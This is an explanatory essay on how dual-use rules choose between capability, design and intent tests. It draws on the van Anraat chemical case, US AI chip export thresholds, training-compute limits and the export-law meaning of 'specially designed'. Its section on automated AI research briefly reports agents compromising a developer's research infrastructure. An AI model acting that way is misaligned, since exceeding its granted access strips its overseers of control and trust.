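# Intent Tests and Capability Tests in the Rules on Dual-Use Technical Work

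## What a rule on dual-use work can ask about

Dual-use work is research, goods or software that can serve both legitimate and seriously harmful ends. Examples include industrial chemicals, machine tools, laboratory work on viruses and some AI systems. Governments seldom want to stop such work outright, because most people who do it have legitimate aims, such as making dyes or vaccines. Instead, they restrict parts of it through export controls, the Chemical Weapons Convention (the treaty that bans chemical weapons), conditions on biology research and criminal law.

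A rule on dual-use work can depend on a property of the thing itself, such as its toxicity or speed, or on the purpose of the person who holds it. The choice determines what evidence officials need, how people get around the rule and how much harmless work it delays. It also matters for AI systems that carry out AI research, where purpose is unusually hard to establish.

### One chemical, four questions

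Thiodiglycol is an ordinary industrial chemical and a direct precursor of mustard gas, so the same shipment could supply a dye works or a weapons plant. In its brochure *Most Traded Scheduled Chemicals* (2014), the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) explains that textile firms use it to carry dye and soften fabric, and that other manufacturers put it into inks, cosmetics, plastics and arthritis drugs. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), recounted how the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat bought more than 1,100 metric tons of it in the United States and Japan between 1984 and 1988 and supplied it to Iraq. Iraqi forces used mustard gas against Iran and against Iraq's own Kurdish population.

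A **capability test** depends on what an item or system can do, whatever anyone intends to do with it. A chemist can determine what a chemical can do without knowing who owns it. Because the answer is the same for every drum of thiodiglycol, the test is easy to apply but cannot distinguish van Anraat's customer from a textile mill.

A **design test** depends on what the maker produced an item for, as shown by the item's properties or its development records. These show little about a commodity chemical, because the liquid is the same whoever buys it, but they show more about hardware. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon includes munitions "specifically designed" to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals, and an engineer can often see that purpose in how a shell is built. Export law has a similar phrase, "specially designed".

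An **intent test** depends on the purpose or knowledge of the person who makes, holds, transfers or uses something. Van Anraat said at his trial that he thought the goods were for the textile industry, the Taipei Times (2005) reported. The Dutch courts did not believe him. According to *Supreme Court of The Netherlands*, a summary of the final ruling by the Dutch human rights lawyers' association NJCM, the judges accepted that from 1986 at the latest he knew Iraq was turning his deliveries into poison gas and would use it in the war. His first shipment had arrived in the summer of 1985, so the trade began before the date from which his knowledge was proven, although the chemical was the same throughout.

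The appeal court convicted him of aiding war crimes on the basis of what he knew, although it found that he had acted only for profit and had no sympathy with the regime's aims. It acquitted him of aiding genocide, as the trial court had done for lack of proof of genocidal intent. If Dutch law had required him to share Iraq's aims, the war crimes conviction would also have been hard to reach. The Convention has its own purpose test, the general purpose criterion, which treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose.

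The remaining option is a **foreseeable-result test**, which depends on what the work is likely to produce, whether or not anyone wants that result. In 1983 another Dutch supplier, KBS, delivered 500 tons of thiodiglycol to Iraq. Reports of Iraqi gas attacks had been multiplying since July 1982, according to Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade. The group adds that the unusual size of the order later led people to assume it was for mustard gas. Under this test, the tonnage, the customer and the war would matter, but KBS's state of mind would not. The link to mustard gas may have been much less obvious to a sales department in 1983 than it looks after the attacks, so a fair version of the test has to judge the seller by what was visible then.

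### What the test attaches to, and when

Each of these questions can attach to an item, an activity, a person or a transaction. A control on thiodiglycol as an item applies wherever the chemical goes. A control on an activity would apply to the step that turns the chemical into mustard gas, no matter who supplied the ingredients. A control on a person might bar sales to the Iraqi state company that placed the orders, even sales of goods that aren't on any list. A control on a transaction would apply to a specific order, based on its quantity and destination. Dutch officials were already working at the transaction level in early 1984, when KBS received another large order for thiodiglycol and the deal fell through on the advice of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

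The point at which a rule applies largely determines when someone has to prove something. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) sorts methods of enforcement by the type of sanction, the stage at which someone acts, and who acts. The last two bear directly on dual-use work. If the work needs a licence before it starts, the applicant usually has to satisfy an official, and both have to argue about what might happen. At the point of transfer there is more evidence, because a buyer has asked for a specific quantity, but the seller sees most of that evidence and the government may see none. After harm, the burden of proof passes to a prosecutor, who can point to victims but must connect them to the defendant.

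Making that connection can take a lot of work. When prosecutors later claimed van Anraat's profits, the law that applied to his case allowed the state to take only what he had earned from the proven crimes. The Hague District Court (2010) therefore had to link his deliveries to nine particular attacks, more than twenty years after the events. It started from an estimate that Iraq had imported 3,225 tons of thiodiglycol, of which it attributed 1,116 to him. It took an expert's figures for the munitions Iraq had filled with mustard gas, then used witnesses' memories of aircraft to work out how many bombs had fallen (four at Zewa, sixteen at Halabja). A customs officer checking a list of controlled chemicals would have needed only the name on the drum, provided the drum was correctly labelled.

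The burden of proof can also shift within a single case. The prosecutors had to prove van Anraat's guilt, but the same court held that he had to show that his business costs were plausible if he wanted them deducted from the profits.

### Evasion and overbreadth

A test can fail through evasion or overbreadth. **Evasion** is doing work the rule was meant to stop, but in a way that its wording doesn't cover or that can't be proved to break it. **Overbreadth** is when a rule covers harmless work it was not meant to stop.

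The Iraqi trade includes examples of evasion by both routes, and exploiting the wording of the rules was the easier one. KBS needed no export licence in 1983 because thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor, was not yet on the Dutch list. According to Stop Wapenhandel, when the government introduced licensing in 1984, it chose a much shorter list than the Foreign Ministry had proposed, after resistance from the Ministry of Economic Affairs. Another Dutch company, Melchemie, supplied Iraq with 1,000 tons of thionyl chloride, also a mustard gas precursor, without needing a licence.

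Other tactics made proof harder to obtain. According to van Anraat's indictment, he hid his dealings behind a Panamanian company based in Switzerland. Prosecutors said that he routed chemicals through Italy, Luxembourg, Switzerland and Singapore under labels such as "flame retardants". The label was plausible because the OPCW brochure lists flame retardant as a use for many of the controlled chemicals it describes, so an inspector who read it on a drum would have had no special reason to look further.

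Overbreadth is easiest to see in a flat ban. Banning thiodiglycol would deprive textile firms of a dye carrier and ink makers of an ingredient. Banning everything in the brochure, which covers the 49 most traded chemicals on two of the Convention's three control lists, would be far worse. Hydrogen cyanide is used to make nylon, phosgene to make polyurethane, and triethanolamine to make hand cleaners and cement. Drafters often deal with this by adding a **release**, an exception for an item or project that a broad first test has caught, but each release gives evaders something new to imitate.

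Evasion covers the harmful cases a rule misses, and overbreadth covers the harmless cases it catches. A stricter rule trades less evasion for more overbreadth only when the drafter keeps the same test and moves its threshold. A rule can have both errors at once, as the Dutch list of 1984 did. An exporter of a listed chemical had to apply for a licence even for a blameless customer, while precursors missing from the list could go to Iraq without one. A longer list would have reduced evasion and increased overbreadth. To reduce both, officials would have needed a further fact, such as the identity of the buyer. Harmful cases also move outside the rule, because a determined buyer studies the list and switches to a chemical or route it doesn't cover, while an honest dye maker has no reason to switch.

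Intent tests also miss some guilty people and burden some innocent ones, although they aim at the guilty more directly. Newsday reported that in a Dutch civil case brought by five Iranian victims over chemicals sold to Iraq, the court cleared one company because it had not known that the buyer would make mustard gas. That may have been true, but a seller who deliberately avoids asking can hope for the same result. (A second company had to pay, but only because it failed to appear, so the ruling against it doesn't show how much evidence of knowledge is enough.) The court that sentenced van Anraat on appeal warned international traders that without "increased vigilance" they could become involved in the gravest crimes. Honest traders who heed that warning will investigate innocent customers and turn some of them away.

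### Rules and standards

Lawyers also distinguish between rules and standards, which is easy to confuse with the distinction between capability and intent. A bright-line rule, such as a speed limit, defines in advance exactly what the law forbids, while a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, requires someone to judge the particular case. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, described the difference as one of timing, since lawmakers give a rule its content before people act and a court gives a standard its content afterwards. Rules typically take more work to write, but standards take more work to apply, both for the person deciding what to do and for the court that judges it later. Kaplow argued that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out how it applies to them.

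He treats length and detail as a separate matter. A rule can run to hundreds of entries or consist of a single number, and a standard can also be short or elaborate.

A drawback of standards is that they can be vague, and Van Anraat raised this in his own case. He argued before the Dutch Supreme Court that the offence of violating the "laws and customs of war" was too vague for him to have intended to assist in it. The court conceded that some vagueness was inevitable but held that the law was clear enough for him to have adjusted his behaviour.

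Capability tests and intent tests can each be written as rules or as standards, as these invented provisions for the thiodiglycol trade illustrate. One might expect capability tests to be rules and intent tests to be standards, because a laboratory can measure a property but a court has to infer a purpose.

| Test | As a bright-line rule | As a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Every export of a listed chemical needs a licence | Every export of a chemical that could contribute materially to a weapon needs a licence |
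| Design | Every shell built to a listed military drawing counts as a weapon | Every shell whose maker designed it to spread toxic chemicals counts as a weapon |
| Intent | No sale without the buyer's signed statement of a textile use | No sale by anyone who knows that the buyer will make weapons |
| Foreseeable result | Every order above a fixed tonnage to a country at war needs a licence | No sale where a careful trader would expect the buyer to make weapons |

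An intent test becomes a bright-line rule when it only requires the buyer to sign a statement of purpose. This makes the test easy to administer, since a clerk can check the statement in a minute, but a dishonest buyer can pass by signing a false one. A capability test written as a standard has no list for evaders to work around, but it leaves honest exporters to guess what an official will later consider "material".

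### Automated AI research

Automated AI research means AI systems choosing, running or interpreting experiments that improve AI systems. Much of it today is done by agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes agents that write research code, monitor training runs and repair faults in its computing infrastructure. The company says it now has an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Since June, its agents' combined running time has exceeded the working time of its research staff. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, and high-level planning makes up very little of what the agents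 produce. OpenAI aims to have a fuller automated researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist published a call for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown the same weekend *Research acceleration* came out.

The purpose of this work is hard to determine because the same activity can serve opposite ends. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use language models to judge other models' output, both for safety training and for grading solutions to problems. In July 2026, OpenAI restricted training on its newest class of models after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For over two weeks, most of the reinforcement learning (training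 by trial and reward) it ran on those models, measured by processor allocation, was for testing safety and security improvements. Someone watching only the processors would have had trouble distinguishing those runs from runs meant to make the models more capable. Reading the research record may not reveal the purpose either, since Toner and colleagues expect heavier automation to leave fewer outputs that people can understand and less time to review them. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes that if automated research crosses a danger threshold, governments should encourage companies to move computing power and staff from the riskiest activities into safety research and wider use of existing AI. The proposal doesn't specify which activities are the riskiest, or whether to identify them by their speed or by the capabilities they aim to develop.

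## Numerical limits on performance and computing power

The simplest capability test is a number that an item must not exceed. Since 2022 the US government has used such numbers to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. Officials and lawmakers in Washington, Brussels, California and New York have also tried to identify the most powerful AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. The chip limits are older, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has twice designed products to fall just under them.

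### The 2022 limit and the A800

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls on dual-use goods. It gives each item on its control list an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and an exporter whose product matches an entry must check whether the destination requires a licence. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added an entry for AI chips, ECCN 3A090, and set a presumption that licences for most sales to China would be refused.

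A chip fell under the entry only if it met two conditions. It had to be able to exchange data with chips other than memory at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it worked on, also had to reach 4,800. The multiplication puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, so 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers count the same as 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The data-transfer condition made sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips that have to keep exchanging results.

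Nvidia's A100 barely met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 4,992 when multiplied by 16, and its interconnect runs at 600 gigabytes per second. Because a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, Nvidia had to bring only one figure below its threshold. Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, told a congressional committee that the company blew fuses on A100 chips to slow the interconnect and left the processing power unchanged. The modified chip, the A800, had an interconnect speed of 400 gigabytes per second. A software setting would not have been enough, since the entry also covered chips that could be programmed to reach 600. The H800 was a similar version of the newer H100.

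Former officials told Allen that people inside the government understood by December 2022 that these sales would defeat the policy. The bureau changed the limits in October 2023.

### Total processing performance and performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the interconnect condition and defined two new measures:

Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the chip

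Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiplying two numbers and adding a third. The formula includes a 2 because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result is used. The die area is the silicon area of the logic chips that use modern three-dimensional transistors.

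The bureau added density to stop buyers from assembling many smaller chips that together matched a restricted one. It then used both measures to define two tiers. The upper tier, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. The lower tier, 3A090.b, covers weaker chips, which exporters could send to China after notifying the bureau and waiting 25 days for objections.

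Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, can be checked against all four conditions. Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* gives its speed as 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16 bits. Both figures yield the same TPP:

296 × 8 = 148 × 16 = 2,368

These speeds already include the factor of 2. No other mode in the specifications gives a higher result. The H20 uses the same die as the H100, which measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) reports the same density for the H20 and 19.4 for the H100.

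| Condition in the 2023 rule | H20 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | 2,368 | Far below |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, and density of 5.92 or more | 2,368 and 2.9 | Density too low |
| TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, and density from 1.6 up to 5.92 | 2,368 and 2.9 | TPP too low by 32 |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, and density from 3.2 up to 5.92 | 2,368 and 2.9 | Density too low by 0.3 |

At 8 bits, a TPP of 2,400 means 300 trillion operations per second. The H20 performs up to 296 trillion, so it needed neither a licence under the chip entry nor a notification. Two smaller chips in the same range, the L20 and the L2, fall just below other limits. The L20 has a TPP of 239 × 8 = 1,912 and a die of about 609 square millimetres, which gives a density of 3.14, below the limit of 3.2. The L2 has a TPP of 193 × 8 = 1,544, below the limit of 1,600.

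The density measure also had the odd side effect of favouring large dies. A chip with the H20's performance on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have exceeded 3.2 and fallen into the lower tier. Nvidia avoided this by using a very large die and disabling much of it, since disabled silicon still counts towards die area.

*Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported on 9 November 2023 that Nvidia already had product samples. The new rule did not take effect until 17 November.

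### What the H20 gave up

The H20's performance was cut far more than the A800's had been. The H100 is more than six times as fast by the rule's measure, so the 2023 limit achieved much of the bureau's aim for training large models. But a chip that is weak at training can still be strong at inference, which means running a finished model. A language model produces text one piece at a time and has to read its stored parameters from memory for each piece, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 reads memory at 4.0 terabytes per second, against 3.35 for the H100, and Patel and colleagues put it more than 20% ahead of the H100 at language-model inference. Nvidia could also restore fast links between chips because the interconnect condition was gone. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* lists a link speed of 900 gigabytes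 per second, more than double the A800's.

The bureau had chosen its measures when inference played little part in building frontier models. As the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* explains, developers now use inference to generate training data and to do reinforcement learning, and newer models answer better when they can compute for longer. The 2023 limits thus became less useful even without a new workaround from Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that about one million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, most of them versions slowed to stay below the thresholds. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its competing Ascend 910B chips that year.

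The same rule was also too broad. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that it covers powerful gaming chips and weaker data-centre chips as well as those needed to train frontier models. The bureau tried to limit this with a release for chips not designed or marketed for data centres, provided their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card exceeded that figure, so the company made a slower version for China. The release adds a design test to an otherwise capability-based rule, because two chips with identical performance can be treated differently depending on whether they were designed or marketed for data centres.

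### Chip policy up to late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security continued to expand its measures, adding controls on high-bandwidth memory in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The Trump administration halted exports of the H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed that decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025), although the chip's specifications had not changed.

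A larger change came in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It lists Nvidia's H200 as an example. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* gives the chip's speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which makes its TPP 15,832. Its memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second is also within the limit. Nvidia advertises a speed of 3,958 trillion, which would give a TPP of 31,664, well over the limit, but that figure assumes the chip can skip calculations involving zeros, which the bureau's definition doesn't allow. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the H200's processing power at more than six times the H20's.

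The conditions attached to this policy make it harder to design chips that fall just within the limit. A chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule, and the bureau caps shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers. A chip made only for China would fail both conditions. Exporters must explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch. In 2023 the bureau was willing to rely on the highest performance claimed in a manufacturer's brochure, but now an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment.

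Falling below the 21,000 limit only gets an application considered, and officials still decide whether to grant the licence. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of the bureau pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

Other recent changes concern who uses the chips. On 31 May 2026 the bureau confirmed that advanced chips need a licence when the buyer's ultimate parent company is in China, wherever the buyer is, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains that a Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could still rent time on one abroad. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips* (2026) describes the response, a 132-page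 rule that makes data centres and chip exporters investigate who owns their customers. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a high risk of diversion. It took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). A performance threshold could not have closed the rental gap, because Chinese companies were renting the same chips as American companies.

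### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a standard language model, a common estimate is six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or piece of a word:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, took roughly 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations to train. Developers know the parameter and token counts before training starts, so they can tell whether a planned model will cross a limit on computing power.

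The legal limits on training are 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A developer with 100,000 H100-class chips running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would reach 10^25 in about three days and 10^26 in 29 days. With the same number of H20s, reaching 10^26 would take about 195 days, assuming the chips still worked together as efficiently. Chip limits and training limits are therefore connected, but a chip limit mostly delays training, and a buyer can make up the delay by getting more chips.

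In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security brought training compute into export law. The new ECCN 4E091 covered the weights of advanced models, which are the learned numbers needed to run a copy. It applied to closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. Open-weight models were exempt because anyone can download them. Closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were also exempt. The second exemption would have loosened the control automatically as open models improved, but it required comparing two models, which is harder to check than a count of operations.

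The rule also measured hardware by computing power. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes an exception that allowed limited amounts of computing power to be exported anywhere except to countries under an arms embargo.

None of this had a real trial. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, calling it too complex and a burden on innovation. (Its June 2026 order against Anthropic, which took two models off the market for a few weeks, did not revive the 10^26 limit.)

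The European Union's AI Act uses a computing threshold to shift the burden of proof. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and its provider takes on extra duties to assess and reduce risks. The provider must notify the European Commission but can argue that the model should not be classified this way. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and number of users. A poorly set threshold therefore does less harm than a poorly set fixed limit, but correcting for it requires someone to judge capability directly.

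California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its duties are mainly about disclosure, so a developer that exceeds that threshold has to publish information but doesn't need permission to continue.

### How compute and capability come apart

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Researchers at Epoch AI and their colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that requires 10^26 operations today would require 10^25 in about 27 months. The uncertainty is large. Their range of five to fourteen months per halving means the tenfold drop could take from about 17 to 47 months.

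One example is V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate above gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of Llama 3.1's total. DeepSeek reported that V3 matched or beat Llama on most of the benchmarks it ran. V3's total is about a third of the threshold for the EU presumption, which Llama's exceeds. The training ran on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limit.

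Distillation means training one model on the output of a stronger one. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several small existing models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its reasoning model R1. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 63.6% for OpenAI's o1-mini. A simple count of the smaller model's training compute leaves out the compute used to train and run the stronger one. The AI Act's recitals include the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is part of what the simple count omits. New York's legislature went further in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025, which treated a distilled copy of a frontier model as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

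Counting only the computing used before release also misses part of a model's capability. A model that spends longer on a problem can give better answers with the same weights, so its capability depends partly on how much computing the user can afford. A regulator could add up the computing used after release, but then a popular model would look dangerous, because a million people asking for recipes also use a lot of computing.

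Training compute is more useful for deciding which models to examine closely than for judging what those models can do. It is least informative about a small model built on another developer's large one.

### Revenue triggers

Some laws also set a threshold for the developer's revenue. SB 53 applies some duties to every developer that crosses 10^26 operations, but only "large" developers must publish a full framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue figure to determine which developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

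The revenue threshold applies to the developer, so a company can't avoid it by training its model more efficiently. Accountants already measure revenue, and including affiliates makes it harder to split a company to stay under the threshold. The threshold also spares start-ups and university groups the cost of compliance. However, it doesn't measure capability. A well-funded laboratory with no product could train a more powerful model than any of its rivals and still escape the duties reserved for large developers. Those duties also reach a fast-growing company late because they depend on the previous year's revenue. The compute threshold in SB 53 does prevent the opposite error of classifying a large retailer as a frontier developer because of its sales.

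### Certainty, ageing and redesign

The argument for numerical limits is mostly Kaplow's argument for rules, which is that people can easily find out what the law requires. An exporter can calculate a chip's total processing performance (TPP) from its datasheet, and officials can check the result.

Making a numerical limit this certain takes work. After the 2022 rule, companies complained to the Bureau of Industry and Security that the industry had no consistent meaning for "operations" and that they couldn't tell how to calculate the limit. One commenter thought only a small group of specialists could follow the rule, and that smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or refuse lawful sales to be safe. The bureau disagreed that only specialists could follow the rule, but it rewrote the formula.

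Critics object that numerical limits become outdated and that designers can aim just below a published limit. As chips improve, a fixed performance limit starts to cover ordinary products, while better algorithms let a dangerous model stay below a fixed training limit. Defenders usually reply that governments can update the numbers, as they have for decades. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced an older measure of computer speed after the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting countries that coordinates controls, agreed on a new one. The AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold without new legislation, and SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes to its definitions every year.

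Updating numerical limits works only if it is fast enough, and for chips it has been slow. The government took about ten months to act after officials saw the problem with the A800. Nvidia had H20 samples within about three weeks of the October 2023 announcement, but the administration took about another seventeen months to halt H20 sales.

A rule can still work when companies redesign their products to comply. If the limit applies to the dangerous property, the redesigned product has to be less dangerous. The A800 lost a third of its interconnect speed but none of its arithmetic speed, so the 2022 limit achieved little. The H20 lost most of its arithmetic speed, which made it worse for training but not for inference. By January 2026 the bureau had added to its test memory bandwidth, which had made the H20 so useful, but it set the limit high enough to allow the H200.

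## How export law decides that something is "specially designed"

Export rules can control chips by speed because speed is the property that worries the government. Most military hardware has no comparable measure. A radiator in an army truck does much the same job as one in a fire engine, and an aircraft has too many parts to list. Export lists therefore name the main item and add any components "specially designed" for it. The phrase is a design test, and for decades American exporters had to apply it without a general definition.

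### Why the phrase needed a definition

The United States keeps two export lists. The Bureau of Industry and Security's Commerce Control List covers dual-use goods, and the State Department's Munitions List covers weapons and military equipment. President Obama ordered a review of the whole system in August 2009, and officials decided to move many less sensitive military parts to the Commerce list. The Munitions List had covered most of these parts with a general phrase about parts designed or modified for military use, so the Commerce list needed a general phrase too. It already used "specially designed", but people disagreed about what that meant.

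The narrowest reading came from the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that coordinates controls on missiles. Under its definition, equipment is specially designed for a missile only if it has no other function or use. A federal appeals court took a broader view in *United States v. Lachman* (2004), a case about the export of an industrial press's control panel to an Indian missile laboratory. According to *ION Comments on "Specially Designed" Definition*, a letter from the seismic equipment maker ION Geophysical, the court rejected 1975 minutes in which American officials told their allies that the phrase meant equipment used solely for a particular purpose.

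Companies chose the reading of "specially designed" they preferred. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2013), which contains the final definition, describes firms that applied the missile regime's definition to everything they made. Others treated a part as controlled if they had altered it even slightly to fit a controlled product. Competitors with similar goods could therefore face very different burdens.

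The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Specially Designed" Definition* (2012), a draft for public comment, set nine objectives, one of which was that exporters, prosecutors and juries should be able to apply the definition without having to "divine the intentions of the original designer". The draft also rejected the broadest reading, under which a part would be specially designed for a controlled item if it was merely "capable of use in" that item, so a general-purpose integrated circuit doesn't become specially designed because someone puts it in a controlled product.

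These two aims are hard to combine, because little is left to examine if capability alone isn't enough and the designer's intention can't be considered. The bureau had run into this problem with a July 2011 draft that tried to leave intention out. Exporters pointed out that if the first customer for a general-purpose component put it into a controlled product, the component would count as specially designed for that product, whatever its developer had planned. The 2012 draft therefore brought back some design intent, and the final definition took effect on 15 October 2013.

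### The two catches

The current definition of "specially designed", in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, has a structure the bureau calls "catch and release". Exporters use the definition only when a list entry contains the term. Paragraph (a) sets out two criteria for catching an item, and an item that meets neither is not specially designed.

Catch (a)(1) covers an item whose development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for meeting or exceeding the performance levels, characteristics or functions in the list entry. Development means everything before serial production, from design research to the testing of prototypes. The bureau took "peculiarly responsible" from its older definition of "required", the word that determines which technical know-how an entry covers. In the example given with that definition, a product needs a licence if it runs at 400 MHz or more.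 A manufacturer using production methods A, B and C can make a product that runs at up to 399 MHz, and adding D and E raises that to 400 MHz or more. Only D and E are "required", although the manufacturer uses all five.

The bureau's hardware example is a garage door opener. One list entry covers equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. A garage door opener sends an encoded signal that could in principle be sent to a charge, but it doesn't meet the test because its range is short and its encoding is simple. A device with a longer range, more advanced encoding and signals specific to blasting caps would meet it. Capability still matters, but only if it comes from the developers' work and matches what the entry describes.

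Catch (a)(2) is much wider than (a)(1). It covers any part, component, accessory, attachment or software "for use in or with" a listed item, however minor. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted ten people with the same facts to reach the same answer, and it doubted that they would agree on which parts were "peculiarly responsible" for a machine's performance. It also noted that an unsophisticated part can be essential to keeping a sophisticated machine running. Only (a)(1) applies to finished products and materials, and none of the releases is available for them.

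### The six releases

Because paragraph (a)(2) covers even washers, the releases in paragraph (b) largely determine which parts count as "specially designed." A part needs to meet only one of them to be released. In the table, a "low-control" product is on no list or is one the government controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, the lightest tier.

| Release | What frees the part | What the exporter has to show |
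|---|---|---|
| (b)(1) | The government has ruled that it isn't specially designed | An official ruling |
| (b)(2) | It is a fastener, washer, spring, wire, solder or another named simple part | What the part is |
| (b)(3) | It matches a part used in a low-control product that is or was in production | The same function and performance, and the same or "equivalent" form and fit |
| (b)(4) | Its developers knew it would serve both controlled and low-control products | Records from the time of development |
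| (b)(5) | Its developers made it for general purposes, with no particular product or type of product in mind | Records from the time of development |
| (b)(6) | Its developers knew it would serve only low-control products, including unlisted ones | Records from the time of development |

Release (b)(3) applies regardless of what the part was originally designed for. The Bureau of Industry and Security illustrated it with a radiator that a company designed in the 1980s for large military transport vehicles. After the price fell, a manufacturer used the same radiator in a fire engine that went into production in 2010. The radiator no longer counts as "specially designed" because it has passed into ordinary commerce.

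The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) uses fuel pumps to explain what "equivalent" means. A company takes a pump from a civil aircraft that is in production and under the lightest controls, and modifies it for a military aircraft. In one version, the company changes only the pump's shape to fit the available space. In the other, it also uses stronger materials so the pump can work at a higher pressure.

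Both pumps are for use in a listed aircraft, so (a)(2) covers them. Neither is a fastener, and we assume the government has issued no ruling on either. Paragraph (b)(3) releases the reshaped pump, because the company changed its form solely to make it fit. It does not release the stronger pump, because that pump's performance has changed.

The bureau's example stops there, but the stronger pump might still qualify for another release. It isn't a general-purpose product, since its developers had aircraft in mind, and (b)(6) doesn't apply because one of those aircraft was military. The remaining option is (b)(4), which releases the pump if the company's records show that it developed the stronger pump for a civil aircraft as well. Without such records, the pump is specially designed. Two companies could therefore make identical high-pressure pumps, one controlled and the other not, because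 of what their engineers wrote down. The controlled pump could still be released later, under (b)(3), if a civil aircraft using the same pump entered production.

### Intention, proved with paperwork

The bureau thus brought intention back into the definition in a form it thought people could check. Releases (b)(4) to (b)(6) depend on what the developers knew during development. The exporter has to prove this with documents from that period, such as concept designs, marketing plans, patent declarations or contracts, which must establish it "in their totality". Later events don't count, including who first bought the part and whether military customers came to dominate the market.

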